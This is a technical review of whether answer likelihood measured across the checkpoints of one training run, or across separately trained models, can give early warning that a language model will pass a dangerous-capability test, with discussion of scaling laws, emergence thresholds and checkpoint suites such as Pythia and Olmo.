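# Tracking answer likelihood across the checkpoints of one training run as early warning of dangerous capability

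## Checkpoints, answer likelihood and the test to be passed

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next piece of it. Developers train the network over weeks or months by feeding it text and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, so that it gives a higher probability to the piece that actually comes next. They save copies during training, and each copy is a working model that they can test while training continues. If a developer worries that the finished model could help somebody break into computer networks, the saved copies might show that ability developing, even while they all still fail the test for it. The candidate signal is the probability that each copy gives to the test's correct answers.

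### Inside a training run

Developers first split the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In each training step, an algorithm compares the network's predictions for a batch of tokens with the tokens that actually followed, then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the errors. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) introduced a family of open models trained on about 2.1 million tokens per step, with a full run taking 143,000 steps, or roughly 300 billion tokens. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in a run.

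Pretraining loss measures how well the run is going. It is the average prediction error per token on general text. For $N$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_N$ it comes to

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

so a loss of 2.0 means that the model gave the right next token a probability of about 13.5 per cent, on a geometric average.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight adjustment, changes on a schedule. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) raised it over the first 2,000 steps of training a model with 7 billion parameters (weights), then lowered it along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak. This planned reduction, called learning-rate decay, itself lowers the loss because smaller steps let the weights settle. A checkpoint from the middle of a run, when the learning rate is still high, is therefore usually somewhat worse than a model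 trained on the same amount of text with the decay completed.

Otherwise identical training runs can differ in their seed, the random choice of initial weights and data order. After pretraining, developers post-train the model by fine-tuning it on chosen examples and applying reinforcement learning. The public normally uses only the post-trained model.

### How likely is the right answer?

Pretraining loss averages over everything in the text, recipes and forum posts included. To learn about one ability, a developer wants the same quantity for the answers to one test. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, spell out the procedure that their widely used testing library follows. Take a question $x$ and its correct answer $y$, which is $m$ tokens long. Join the two, drop the answer's last token (nothing after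 it needs predicting) and pass the result through the model once. The output contains a probability distribution for every position, so this single pass yields the probability of each answer token, given the question and the answer tokens before it. Then add up the logarithms:

$$\ln P(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \ln p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

This sum is the answer likelihood. The model receives the right answer instead of writing its own, and the calculation uses the probability the model gave to each piece of that answer.

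Long answers get low values merely for being long, so researchers divide by length. Dividing by the number of tokens ties the figure to the tokeniser, the program that cuts up the text, and different model families use different ones. The number of bytes in the answer does not depend on the tokeniser (a plain English letter takes one byte), which is the reason for the unit that most of the recent work uses, bits per byte:

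$$\text{bits per byte} = -\frac{\ln P(y \mid x)}{B \ln 2}$$

Here $B$ is the answer's length in bytes, and the factor $\ln 2$ converts natural logarithms to bits. Lower values are better. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) uses the same definition for test answers, and *Byte Language Models* (2026) applies the conversion to whole documents by multiplying the loss per token by the ratio of tokens to bytes, then dividing by $\ln 2$. The choice of unit matters little within one run, because the tokeniser never changes, but it matters a lot when comparing models from different makers.

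In a made-up example, the question is which part of a cell releases most of its energy, and the reference answer is "mitochondria", which is 12 bytes long and split into three tokens. An early checkpoint gives the tokens probabilities of 1/16, 1/2 and 1/4. Their product is 1/128, which is −4.85 in natural logarithms or −7 in bits. Dividing 7 bits by 12 bytes gives about 0.58 bits per byte. A later checkpoint gives probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/2, with a product of 1/16, so the figure falls to 4/12, or about 0.33. If both checkpoints also give the first token of "chloroplast" a probability of 0.4, and the model answers by writing the most probable token each time, both start on the wrong word and score zero, even though the right answer is eight times as likely at the later checkpoint.

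The figure also depends on things that have little to do with ability. A correct answer usually has many possible wordings, and the formula scores only one of them. The prompt's format matters too. Biderman and colleagues put the same set of science questions to several models in two common prompt styles. Mistral-7B scored 50.1 per cent in one style and 72.4 in the other, while GPT-NeoX-20B fell from 38.0 to 26.6. Those are accuracies of different finished models, not likelihoods along a run. Still, if the better format varies between models, it may well vary between an early and a late checkpoint, and part of a rising trend would then come from the model handling the format better. A developer has to at least keep the prompt fixed across all checkpoints, though this doesn't fully remove the problem.

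### Tests that stay at zero

A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model can do something that would help cause serious harm. Typical subjects include finding and exploiting software flaws, and the laboratory knowledge needed to produce a pathogen. Developers use the results to decide what safeguards a model needs. Some tests are question sets with an answer key. Others set a task, such as breaking into a simulated network, and the grader checks only whether the model succeeded.

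The test is normally scored pass-fail, with no partial credit. A task with many steps fails if any step fails, so a model that misses one step gets the same zero as a model that is far from succeeding. On multiple-choice questions with four options, guessing scores 25 per cent, and a model can stay at that level for as long as it might stay at zero on other tasks. When the score starts to rise after such a stretch, the rise is usually called emergence.

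Harmless benchmarks show how long a score can stay near zero during training. The finished 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model of Ettinger and colleagues scored 2.0 per cent on a set of LeetCode programming problems after 5.5 trillion tokens of pretraining and two shorter stages. It scored 65.8 per cent on HumanEval, an easier programming test. Anyone tracking only the LeetCode score through that run would almost certainly have seen a flat line from beginning to end.

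Developers already use answer likelihood when accuracy is too low to compare models. Ettinger and colleagues wanted to use small trial models to choose training data, but found that such models score at chance on mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, so they built a suite of tests that reports bits per byte. On a smaller scale, *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers* compares models in bits per byte on calculation problems with three or more operands, where every model got only a few per cent exactly right. Both used the measure to choose between ways of building a model. Raising an alarm about a run in progress places greater demands on the measure, and none of these tasks tests a hazardous capability.

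Answer likelihood also requires a known correct answer, so the Olmo suite covers only tasks that have an answer key or human-written answers. A virology question set could qualify. A simulated break-in has no single right transcript, so a developer would need a written solution whose likelihood it could measure, and a model might well succeed by another route that this likelihood didn't reflect.

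### The published checkpoints

Researchers outside the large developers depend on checkpoint suites, which are published sets of checkpoints from one or more training runs. The classic suite is Pythia, which has eight model sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Biderman and colleagues trained each size twice, once on a text collection called the Pile and once on a copy without near-duplicates. Each of the 16 models has 154 checkpoints: the untrained network, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then one every 1,000 steps to the end. The eight models trained on each version of the Pile were given the same text in the same order. Earlier suites had far fewer checkpoints; by Biderman and colleagues' count, OPT offered two for its least-covered model and GPT-Neo 30.

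Even this spacing is coarse in the part of training where it matters. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed four simple language tasks through the Pythia checkpoints. They found that attention heads (small components inside the network) needed for one of the tasks form at about 2 to 8 billion tokens, in models of very different size. That window holds three or four checkpoints, and there are none between step 512 and step 1,000, so no study of these models can time an early signal there to much better than two billion tokens. Cost also often keeps researchers from using all the checkpoints they have. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) evaluated seven per Pythia model in most of its experiments for this reason.

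Pythia's 300 billion tokens are also few by the standards of the larger open models that the Allen Institute for AI has since published. Arora, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, trained models of 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters on up to 6 trillion tokens. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) could draw 32 checkpoints from the first stage of the 7-billion run, each labelled with its step and token count. The Olmo 3 release, at 7 and 32 billion parameters, includes every intermediate checkpoint. But Olmo 3's base training has three stages, moving from up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text to 100 billion of selected mathematics, code and question-answering material, and then to long documents. A trend that crosses from one stage into the next mixes the effects of more training and different text.

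*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) has the finest checkpoint spacing, with a checkpoint every 100 steps for a model of 1.6 billion parameters. Anyone can replay a single training step on ordinary hardware and get exactly the same numbers, which makes it easier to study one stretch of training closely. But replaying the same run does not show how results would vary across runs.

The common weakness of these suites, including the original Pythia, is that they have only one run per configuration. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) added nine seeds at each of five sizes, which gave 45 new runs and about 7,000 checkpoints, but they lacked the computing power to go beyond 410 million parameters. They also mention a set of ten 7-billion-parameter models with different seeds, whose intermediate checkpoints are not public. Repeating large runs still takes a lot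 of computing power. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports using about 1.07 trillion tokens for one group of its 3-billion-parameter experiments, and its main results rest on single runs, with two extra seeds for the configuration that mattered most. The sets of ten runs with public checkpoints are therefore of small models, and researchers studying large open models mostly have to rely on a single run.

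### Two ways to extrapolate

Suppose a developer is 60 per cent of the way through a training run and wants to know whether the finished model will pass a test that every checkpoint so far has failed. The developer has two sets of points to extrapolate from.

The within-run trend uses the run's own checkpoints, which share the same size, seed and tokeniser but differ in the number of tokens processed and the learning rate. Because these two change together, a fall in bits per byte late in the run could come from either.

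The across-model trend uses separately trained models, typically smaller and already finished. Each has completed its own learning-rate decay, which avoids that problem but introduces others. The models differ in size, random seed and usually the number of training tokens. If they come from several developers, they also differ in data and tokeniser. These differences are unusually small in Pythia, where all sizes in a set train on the same tokens in the same order, but the initial weights and peak learning rate still vary, the latter from 0.001 for the smallest model to 0.00012 for the largest.

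According to Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) in *Position*, developers can forecast a model's final pretraining loss with reasonable accuracy from its size and the computing budget. They call this the notable exception in a field that seldom predicts anything before training. They add that laboratories compare a run with its forecast to catch problems early, but they base this on personal communication and know of no clear public account of the practice. They regard predicting abilities in general, and behaviour that bears on safety, as an open problem, although some test scores have proved predictable.

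A forecast becomes a warning when someone sets a rule in advance, for example that an alarm sounds when bits per byte on the test falls below a set value. Lead time is the number of training steps or days between the alarm and the event it predicts, which here is the first checkpoint that passes the test. Lead time can be short when measured in days. Pretraining the larger Olmo 3 model on general text took about 45 days, so an alarm nine-tenths of the way through would have left roughly four days before the next stage began.

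A false alarm is an alarm in a run where the predicted ability never appears. A single run can show that an alarm rule worked once, but not how often it gives false alarms. Counting them requires runs that end without the ability, which small models can provide. Van der Wal and colleagues found that on four of their harder multiple-choice tests, no model up to 410 million parameters did better than guessing, even at the end of training. Any alarm for those tests in those runs would be false.

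There are four competing views on which trend to trust. The first is that pretraining loss is enough, because models with equal loss have equal abilities, whatever their size or training length. Checkpoints and finished models would then lie on the same curve. The second is that the run's own history should take priority, because its checkpoints share the size, data and seed of the model in question. The third is that separately trained, finished models predict better, because a checkpoint whose learning rate has not yet decayed is a poor stand-in for a finished model. The fourth is that answer likelihood changes at the same time as an ability arrives, so it detects the ability without giving advance warning.

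## The view that equal loss means equal ability

Suppose a developer trains two language models on the same text, with the same tokeniser and the same architecture (the design of the network). One is large and halfway through its training run, the other is small and has finished training, and both have a pretraining loss of 2.1. On the view that equal loss means equal ability, the two models will get about the same score on any test, and the developer can ignore their size and training history.

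The argument begins with the loss itself. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the formula that researchers most often fit to it, which in common notation is

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and $E$ is the loss that would remain with a model of unlimited size and unlimited data. Researchers estimate the other constants from trained models. Many combinations of $N$ and $D$ give the same loss. The view adds that a test score $S$ depends on size and training length only through the loss, so that $S = g(L(N, D))$ for some function $g$. If so, the checkpoints of one run trace out $g$ as $D$ grows and $N$ stays fixed, and a family of finished models traces out the same $g$ as $N$ grows. The two trends must then agree wherever they cover the same losses.

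Lourie and colleagues call this view the "perplexity-capability correspondence" (perplexity is $e^L$, where $L$ is the loss) and assume it in their method for drawing conclusions from small experiments. Snell and colleagues (2024) also rely on it when they forecast emergence.

The definition of loss doesn't imply that models with equal loss have equal ability. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that a model's loss on a correct answer need not match its average loss, since some documents have much higher losses than others. And if a question resembles nothing in the training text, the model's size may affect its ability to answer even when loss is equal.

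### Three long runs and 28 short ones

Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, the two smaller ones on 3 trillion tokens and the largest on 2.5 trillion. The text was four parts English to one part Chinese. About every 43 billion tokens, they tested a checkpoint on 12 datasets covering six kinds of task in each language. The table gives the correlation between pretraining loss and score on the English tests, across the checkpoints of all three models.

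| Test | Task | Rank correlation | Linear correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Trivia questions answered from memory | −0.996 | −0.994 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing the likeliest continuation of a scene | −0.996 | −0.994 |
| RACE | Reading comprehension | −0.977 | −0.963 |
| WinoGrande | Working out whom or what a pronoun refers to | −0.978 | −0.988 |
| MMLU | School, college and professional exam questions | −0.804 | −0.903 |
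| GSM8K | Mathematical word problems | −0.975 | −0.874 |

A rank correlation of −1 would mean that whenever one checkpoint had a lower loss than another, it also had a higher score.

These figures are somewhat weaker evidence for the view than they look. Loss falls and scores rise in almost any healthy run, so the checkpoints of a single model would produce a strong correlation whether or not size matters. The overlap between the models is better evidence. At a loss of around 2.00, for instance, models of two different sizes had indistinguishable TriviaQA scores. When Du and colleagues plotted the same scores against the computing power used, the curves for the three sizes separated on most tests.

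Those were all checkpoints, so Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models from scratch to completion, using 300 million to 6 billion parameters and 33 to 500 billion tokens. They matched each model's learning-rate schedule to the length of its run. The final scores again fell largely on common curves, regardless of model size and training length.

Early warning depends on comparing checkpoints with finished models, and the evidence for that comparison is weaker. When Du and colleagues added the smaller models' intermediate checkpoints to the plot, they saw the same trend with "larger variance". They didn't quantify that variance, and the correlations in the table cover only the three long runs. The learning rate, which is still high in the middle of a run, is an obvious possible cause. The plots support a shared trend, but a developer can't use them to estimate how wrong a forecast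 might be if it used finished models to predict a checkpoint's score, or the reverse.

Du and colleagues also checked two families of models they had not trained. For Pythia, they computed the loss of the published checkpoints, and the different sizes fell on the same curve on all six tests they checked. For LLaMA, a family with 7 to 65 billion parameters, they had no intermediate checkpoints, so they read losses and scores off the figures in the original LLaMA paper. Most of the points followed one trend, but while LLaMA-65B's loss was above 1.8, it scored worse than smaller models with the same loss. This stretch covers only the first 10 per cent of its training tokens. Du and colleagues suspect that smoothing in the published curves distorted these early points, but they had no way to check. If the effect is real, equal loss is a poor basis for comparing a large model's earliest checkpoints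 with small finished models.

### The threshold near a loss of 2.2

On eight of the 12 tests, scores improved from the beginning of training. On the other four (MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K), all three models scored at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, then improved gradually. This flat stretch probably explains MMLU's weaker rank correlation, because the early checkpoints all score around 25 per cent and their order is more or less random.

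The four tests surprisingly share a threshold despite differing in language, prompt style and form of answer. Du and colleagues suggest that difficulty separates them from the other eight. RACE uses multiple-choice questions in much the same format as MMLU, but the model is given a passage containing the answers, and RACE scores rise from the start.

Du and colleagues then define emergence by loss. An ability is emergent if models with higher pretraining loss lack it and models with lower pretraining loss have it. With the score rescaled so that chance is zero,

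$$S(L) = \begin{cases} f(L) & \text{if } L < \eta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\eta$ is the threshold and $f$ rises as the loss falls. The older definition, by Wei and colleagues, called an ability emergent if large models had it and small ones did not. It comes out as a special case: with the number of training tokens fixed, a larger model has a lower loss, so a threshold in loss implies a threshold in size.

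Du and colleagues tested whether the flat stretch was an effect of pass-fail scoring, because Schaeffer and colleagues had argued that emergence often disappears when researchers use a score with partial credit. They scored the checkpoints again on MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures. The first was the probability given to the correct option, which stayed flat and then rose once the loss had passed the same threshold. The second was the Brier score, which for each question adds up the squared differences between the probabilities the model gives to the options and the ideal answer (1 for the correct option, 0 for the rest), so a lower score is better.

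The Brier score improved before the threshold, and Du and colleagues explain why this wasn't progress. On four-option questions with the correct letters evenly spread, a model that always puts all its probability on A gets an average Brier score of 1.5, and one that always gives each option 25 per cent gets 0.75. Neither model uses the question, so the score can improve from 1.5 to 0.75 without any knowledge of the answers. Only a score below 0.75 requires such knowledge, and the checkpoints did not get below 0.75 until they had passed the threshold.

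If the threshold is real, a developer could use it to raise an alarm without running the test on the new model. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a run has reached a loss of 2.30 and the developer forecasts a final loss of 2.15. If an earlier model, trained on the same data with the same tokeniser, began to score above chance on the test at a loss of 2.20, the developer should expect the new model to do so before the run ends. Forecasting the final loss is the one step that developers already do reasonably well.

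A loss threshold is known only after someone has trained a model past it, so it can't be known in advance for the first model to acquire a dangerous ability. Du and colleagues likewise conclude that extrapolating the scores of models with higher loss will not predict an emergent ability. The threshold also marks only the point where scores rise above chance, which may be far below a passing score. The evidence for a threshold of 2.2 comes from three training runs on one developer's corpus. The Pythia models can't be used to test it, because even the largest performs at chance on MMLU and GSM8K.

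### OPT checkpoints and a toy problem

Two years earlier, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues had tested the same idea in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022), using OPT, an open family of models that share their data and tokeniser. They tested 18 to 36 checkpoints for each of six sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 74 multiple-choice tasks from the BIG-Bench collection, with two worked examples in each prompt. The average accuracy curves of the six sizes largely overlapped when plotted against validation perplexity (perplexity on text kept out of training), but separated when plotted against computing power, number of tokens or number of steps.

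Xia and colleagues also suggest why the rule might hold. They classed individual tokens in held-out books by whether the model's prediction of each was still improving, had settled, or was getting worse. Models of different sizes went through much the same changes at the same overall perplexity. The researchers conclude that models of all sizes learn the same things in the same order, so a model's loss shows how far along that order it has got.

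They also found thresholds. On six tasks where finished models improve suddenly with size, accuracy rose sharply once perplexity fell below 8, a loss of about 2.08. But across the checkpoints of single runs, they saw smooth growth on those tasks, with a lot of fluctuation. This can be reconciled with Du and colleagues' result, which includes a gradual climb after the threshold. A handful of finished models can miss the middle of that climb, which closely spaced checkpoints show.

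On these multiple-choice tasks, both correct and incorrect options became more probable during training, and the gap between them opened only late. Du and colleagues use this finding to argue that the perplexity of the correct option is the wrong measure for a multiple-choice test, because a model may assign every option a higher probability without getting any better at picking the right one. A developer tracking bits per byte on such a test could therefore see steady improvement while the model can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

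Xia and colleagues also report two exceptions to the overlap. First, one group of tokens got steadily harder for the 1.3-billion-parameter model after the first tenth of its training, while larger models did worse on them for a time and then recovered. This difference remained when the models were compared at equal perplexity. Second, the researchers deliberately generated text to which a 125-million-parameter model assigns high probability and a 30-billion-parameter model assigns low probability, by subtracting one model's probabilities from the other's at each token. The text was grammatical but implausible. As training continued, the smallest model assigned it higher and higher probability, while the larger models did so at first and then reversed. Models with equal validation perplexity assigned this text different probabilities. Equal loss on general text therefore did not rule out differences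 on unusual text, and hazardous material may well be unusual.

In a more recent replication, *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025) used a problem simple enough to control completely. They trained four tiny transformers, with 212,000 to 10.7 million parameters, on sequences of points. Each sequence came from repeatedly applying one random rotation. The researchers cut the sequences into pieces, labeled each piece and shuffled the pieces together. When a label reappeared, the model had to recall which sequence it stood for and continue from where that sequence had stopped.

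The larger models acquired this recall after fewer training examples, but all four sizes made the switch at a held-out loss of about 0.065. This loss is a mean squared error, so it can't be compared with the 2.2 figure. The exception was one comparison in which the smallest model switched at a loss about 0.02 higher than the others. Predicting the second point after a label is a separate skill in these models, and it began to improve at a loss slightly above 0.1. Two skills had different thresholds even within one small task, so a developer couldn't safely apply one ability's threshold to another.

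### What shifts the curve

The broadest recent test concerns answer likelihood directly. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, measured over 6,000 checkpoints on nine question sets. For a given training set-up, they found that the loss on the correct answers follows the pretraining or validation loss along a shifted power law:

$$L_{\text{test}} \approx K\,(L_{\text{val}} - E_{\text{val}})^{\kappa} + E_{\text{test}}$$

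The two $E$ terms are the lowest losses reachable with that training data, and $K$ and $\kappa$ are fitted constants. Checkpoints from different points in training, seeds and model sizes all lay on one curve. The fit held even on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions on which one of the models never beat chance. The fit was less exact for the earliest checkpoints.

They then changed one part of the set-up at a time. Changing the tokeniser moved the curve slightly, as did replacing the transformer with Mamba, an architecture that processes sequences very differently. Model size, context length and optimiser settings had almost no effect. Changing the training text had a large effect, and even removing near-duplicates from the Pile shifted the curve slightly.

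This strongly supports treating checkpoints and separate models as interchangeable, provided that the data stay the same. It also suggests that answer likelihood is partly redundant. If the test loss is a fixed function of the pretraining loss, a developer mainly needs answer likelihoods from some checkpoints to fit the function's constants for this corpus and test, and can then track the pretraining loss. But Mayilvahanan and colleagues' main results are averages over question sets, and the models they trained themselves had only about 420 million parameters. They also measured likelihood, not accuracy. Lourie and colleagues cite the result as showing that models with equal perplexity have equal capabilities, which is more than the measurements show.

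*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compares several ways of expanding the training data at several model sizes. All the runs fall on a single curve when bits per byte on the correct answers to GSM8K, TriviaQA and HumanEval is plotted against validation bits per byte. The same is true of average accuracy on five easier tests. The relation is looser across families of models, but still strong. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites earlier work that found a correlation of about −0.95 between bits per character and benchmark scores for 31 models. That leaves roughly a tenth of the variation unexplained, which is a lot when predicting whether a particular model will pass a particular test.

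Some training choices change the relationship between loss and ability. *Nexus* (2026) presents a modified optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) that reaches nearly the same pretraining loss as the ordinary one but gives better benchmark results. Mayilvahanan and colleagues had found that the choice of optimiser had almost no effect on this relationship, but an optimiser designed to improve generalisation is a harder test of that finding than the ones they tried. The network's shape can also matter. In *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026), a network with 64 wide layers had a clearly lower training loss than one with 256 narrow layers after the same 250 billion tokens, but did slightly worse on the tests.

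*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares models that differ only in weight decay, a setting that pulls the weights towards zero during training. In three of the five groups of models, some with similar pretraining performance performed differently after fine-tuning. In some cases, the model with the lower loss also did worse.

*Muon Meets Mamba* (2026) is weaker evidence. A loss gap of 0.017 between two optimisers made no consistent difference to the scores of a 130-million-parameter model, but the gap is tiny, and models of that size score close to chance on several of the tests.

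All of these exceptions come from comparing models trained with different recipes. The optimiser, network shape and weight decay normally stay fixed within one run, so the exceptions weaken the trend across models more than the trend within a run. They matter for a developer who forecasts a large model's ability from small ones, because depth and width usually change with size even when the rest of the recipe doesn't.

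### Average loss and one dangerous task

The losses in these studies come from different corpora and tokenisers, so Du and colleagues' threshold of 2.2, the 2.08 for OPT and the 1.8 below which LLaMA-65B rejoined its family can't be compared directly. Du and colleagues propose measuring all models on a public validation set, with a correction for vocabulary. That would put the losses in the same units, but equal losses still wouldn't mean equal ability. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured loss in bits per byte on common validation text, models trained on different data still lay on different curves.

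The same problem can occur within a single run if the training text changes between stages, as it did for Olmo 3, because a curve fitted to the first stage may not apply to the second. A developer who changes the training text late in a run, which seems to be common, would have to refit the curve with few checkpoints and little time left.

A harder problem for the view is that any one skill counts for very little in the average loss. If one token in 100,000 comes from text about some hazardous skill, and the model's loss on those tokens falls by 1.0, the overall loss falls by only 0.00001. *Nexus* treats a difference in loss as non-trivial only above 0.01, which is a thousand times as large. Two models could therefore differ greatly on the hazardous material while their reported pretraining losses were identical. Similarly, if a developer filtered virology papers out of the corpus, the average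 loss would barely change, but the curve relating it to virology test scores could shift a lot, since the choice of data strongly affects such curves. None of these studies measured a hazardous capability, so the size of these effects on a test of one is unknown.

Even if the rule held perfectly, it would leave the shape of $g$ open, so the ability at a lower loss could still be a surprise. Lourie and colleagues, who accept the rule, also cite an earlier finding that as few as 39 per cent of tasks scale reliably. This uncertainty matters most for the largest runs, which reach lower losses than earlier models did. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) describes conditions in which a smaller model can't match a larger one's loss even with unlimited data, because it never learns part of the training distribution. At such losses the developer has no finished small model to compare with, and the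 only points on the curve are the run's own checkpoints.

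## The view that a run's own history predicts it best

Even when other models are available for comparison, there is a case for extrapolating from the run itself. Its checkpoints share the same size, architecture and seed, and the same mix of training text unless the developer changes it partway. A forecast from them then has to extrapolate only the length of training, whereas a forecast from smaller models has to extrapolate size too. The checkpoints also reflect choices specific to the model that may become dangerous, such as leaving virology papers out of the corpus or using an unusual network shape.

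In return, the developer has to trust the shape of a single curve beyond the last point on it.

### Why the size term drops out

The loss formula that Lourie and colleagues give, $L(N, D) = E + A/N^{\alpha} + B/D^{\beta}$, has a size term, $A/N^{\alpha}$, and a token term, $B/D^{\beta}$. Fitting it across models means estimating five constants. Within one run, $N$ stays at some value $N_0$, so the size term is a fixed number and can join $E$:

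$$L(D) = E_0 + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}, \qquad E_0 = E + \frac{A}{N_0^{\alpha}}$$

Of the three remaining constants, $E_0$ is the loss this model would approach with unlimited text. The developer doesn't need to know how much of that loss comes from the model's limited size.

As an illustration with invented numbers, take a run whose loss follows

$$L(D) = 1.80 + 0.40 \times \left(\frac{D}{100\ \text{billion}}\right)^{-0.301}$$

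The loss is 2.20 at 100 billion tokens, 2.09 at 300 billion and 2.00 at 1 trillion. If the developer had reason to expect some ability to appear at a loss of 2.10, they could solve for $D$ and estimate that it would appear at about 260 billion tokens.

In a real run, the developer doesn't know that the floor is 1.80 and may not be able to infer it from the checkpoints. If the checkpoints cover 100 to 300 billion tokens, curves with floors of 1.70 and 1.90 can both match the losses at the two ends of that range and stay within about 0.002 of the original curve in between. At 1 trillion tokens they give losses of 1.99 and 2.01, so the wrong floor barely changes the loss forecast. But the curve with the lower floor reaches 2.00 at 900 billion tokens and the other at 1.3 trillion, because the curve is so flat by then that a small error in loss produces a large error in when the run is predicted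 to reach it.

Donaghy and colleagues had the same problem with OPEN-1B. They left out the first 5 billion tokens, when the learning rate and batch size were still rising, and fitted a power law to the other 395 billion. Their curve has no floor because they could not identify one over that range. The fit was better for the loss on a fixed held-out set than for the loss on the training batches (an $R^2$ of 0.93 against 0.71), so the held-out loss is probably the better one to extrapolate.

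*How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) tested whether a run's earlier loss predicts its later loss. At each of four learning rates, the researchers fitted a curve with a floor to the loss of a 2-billion-parameter model up to 120 billion tokens, then kept training to about 200 billion. The forecasts were close at three of the rates. At the lowest rate, the loss had not begun to level off by 120 billion tokens, and the fitted curve fell too steeply after that point. An alarm that relied on that curve would have gone off too early. The test was also fairly easy, because the forecasts covered only two-thirds more tokens than the curve was fitted to.

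### Predicting the final loss from a third of a run

The broadest evidence comes from Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*. They gathered the published losses of 485 pretrained models, in more than 40 families that include Pythia, OPT and OLMo, and estimated over 1,000 scaling laws (fitted formulas of the kind above). In most of their experiments they set aside the largest model in a family, fitted the five-constant formula to the smaller ones, and predicted the largest model's loss later in training. They measured the miss as absolute relative error, averaged over the $n$ checkpoints they predicted:

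$$\text{ARE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|L_i - \hat{L}_i|}{L_i}$$

where $L_i$ is the true loss and $\hat{L}_i$ the predicted one. The best error they typically obtained was 4 per cent. They don't think anyone should expect much better, since repeat runs of the same model can differ by up to 3.5 per cent. As a baseline, they tried assuming that the largest model would do no better than the best of the smaller ones, which missed by 18 per cent on average.

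Earlier studies mostly used only finished models, on the theory that checkpoints are uninformative before the learning rate has decayed. Choshen and colleagues tested this by fitting the formula to different portions of each run. Using only the end of training gave significantly worse predictions than using whole loss curves. They don't give a single figure for the gain, which varies between model families.

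The very beginning of a run is an exception, since the loss often spikes or rises there. Choshen and colleagues advise discarding roughly the first 10 per cent of checkpoints. For some models, including OPT and Pythia, the error was above 15 per cent when they used every checkpoint and fell to between 4 and 10 per cent when they dropped checkpoints from the first 10 billion tokens. Dropping fewer gave noisier results, and dropping more changed little. For Pythia, 10 billion tokens is only about 3 per cent of the run, so the 10 per cent rule is rough.

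Choshen and colleagues also predicted each model's final loss from its own early checkpoints, and found that this generally becomes possible about a third of the way through training. They took the constants of the size term from earlier research. This should matter little, because with $N$ fixed those constants only shift the floor, and the fit can shift it back. The borrowed values matter more when the forecast crosses from one size to another. They predicted the loss of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model to within 1 per cent from checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter model. For OPT-175B they missed by 37, 25 and 15 per cent when they started from models of 8.7, 13 and 30 billion parameters. A forecast from the run's own checkpoints avoids this source of error.

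A third of the way through a run is early enough to be useful. In a run like the 45-day pretraining of the larger Olmo 3 model, that point would come on about day 15, with a month of training left.

The forecast may not be precise enough for a warning. Choshen and colleagues wanted to help researchers choose between designs, and for that purpose even an error of 20 per cent can be tolerable. In the invented run above, the loss falls by only 0.09 between 300 billion and 1 trillion tokens, and an error of 4 per cent at the end would be 0.08, nearly the whole of the predicted change. A forecast within a single run may well do better than 4 per cent, since differences between seeds don't affect it, but Choshen and colleagues give no overall figure for that case. Their measure also treats overestimates and underestimates alike, though the difference matters for a warning, because predicting too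 high a loss means missing an ability that arrives.

Choshen and colleagues predicted loss. They recorded benchmark scores where available but did not predict them, so their work doesn't show that their one-third rule holds for answer likelihood, let alone for passing a test.

### Do mid-training checkpoints really help?

Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(MIS)FITTING*, are less convinced that checkpoints improve a fit. They surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws, then did their own refits, varying one choice at a time. They used two collections of models, none above about 1 billion parameters. They compared fits to the final checkpoints alone with fits to all the mid-training checkpoints and fits that left out the first 10, 20 or 50 per cent of training. Mid-training checkpoints sometimes gave more stable fits, but the researchers call the effect "unreliable" and say it depends on the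 other choices.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Choshen and colleagues measured how far a forecast missed the loss of a model they had set aside. Li and colleagues checked whether the fitted law stayed stable and how closely it resembled the one Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022. A fit could forecast well without resembling that law, or resemble it and forecast badly. Li and colleagues also focused largely on how to divide a computing budget between model size and data, which depends on both the size term and the token term. A single-run forecast doesn't need to separate the two. Li and colleagues' result is a good reason to doubt that checkpoints improve every fit, but it doesn't overturn the finding that a run's final loss can be predicted from its first third.

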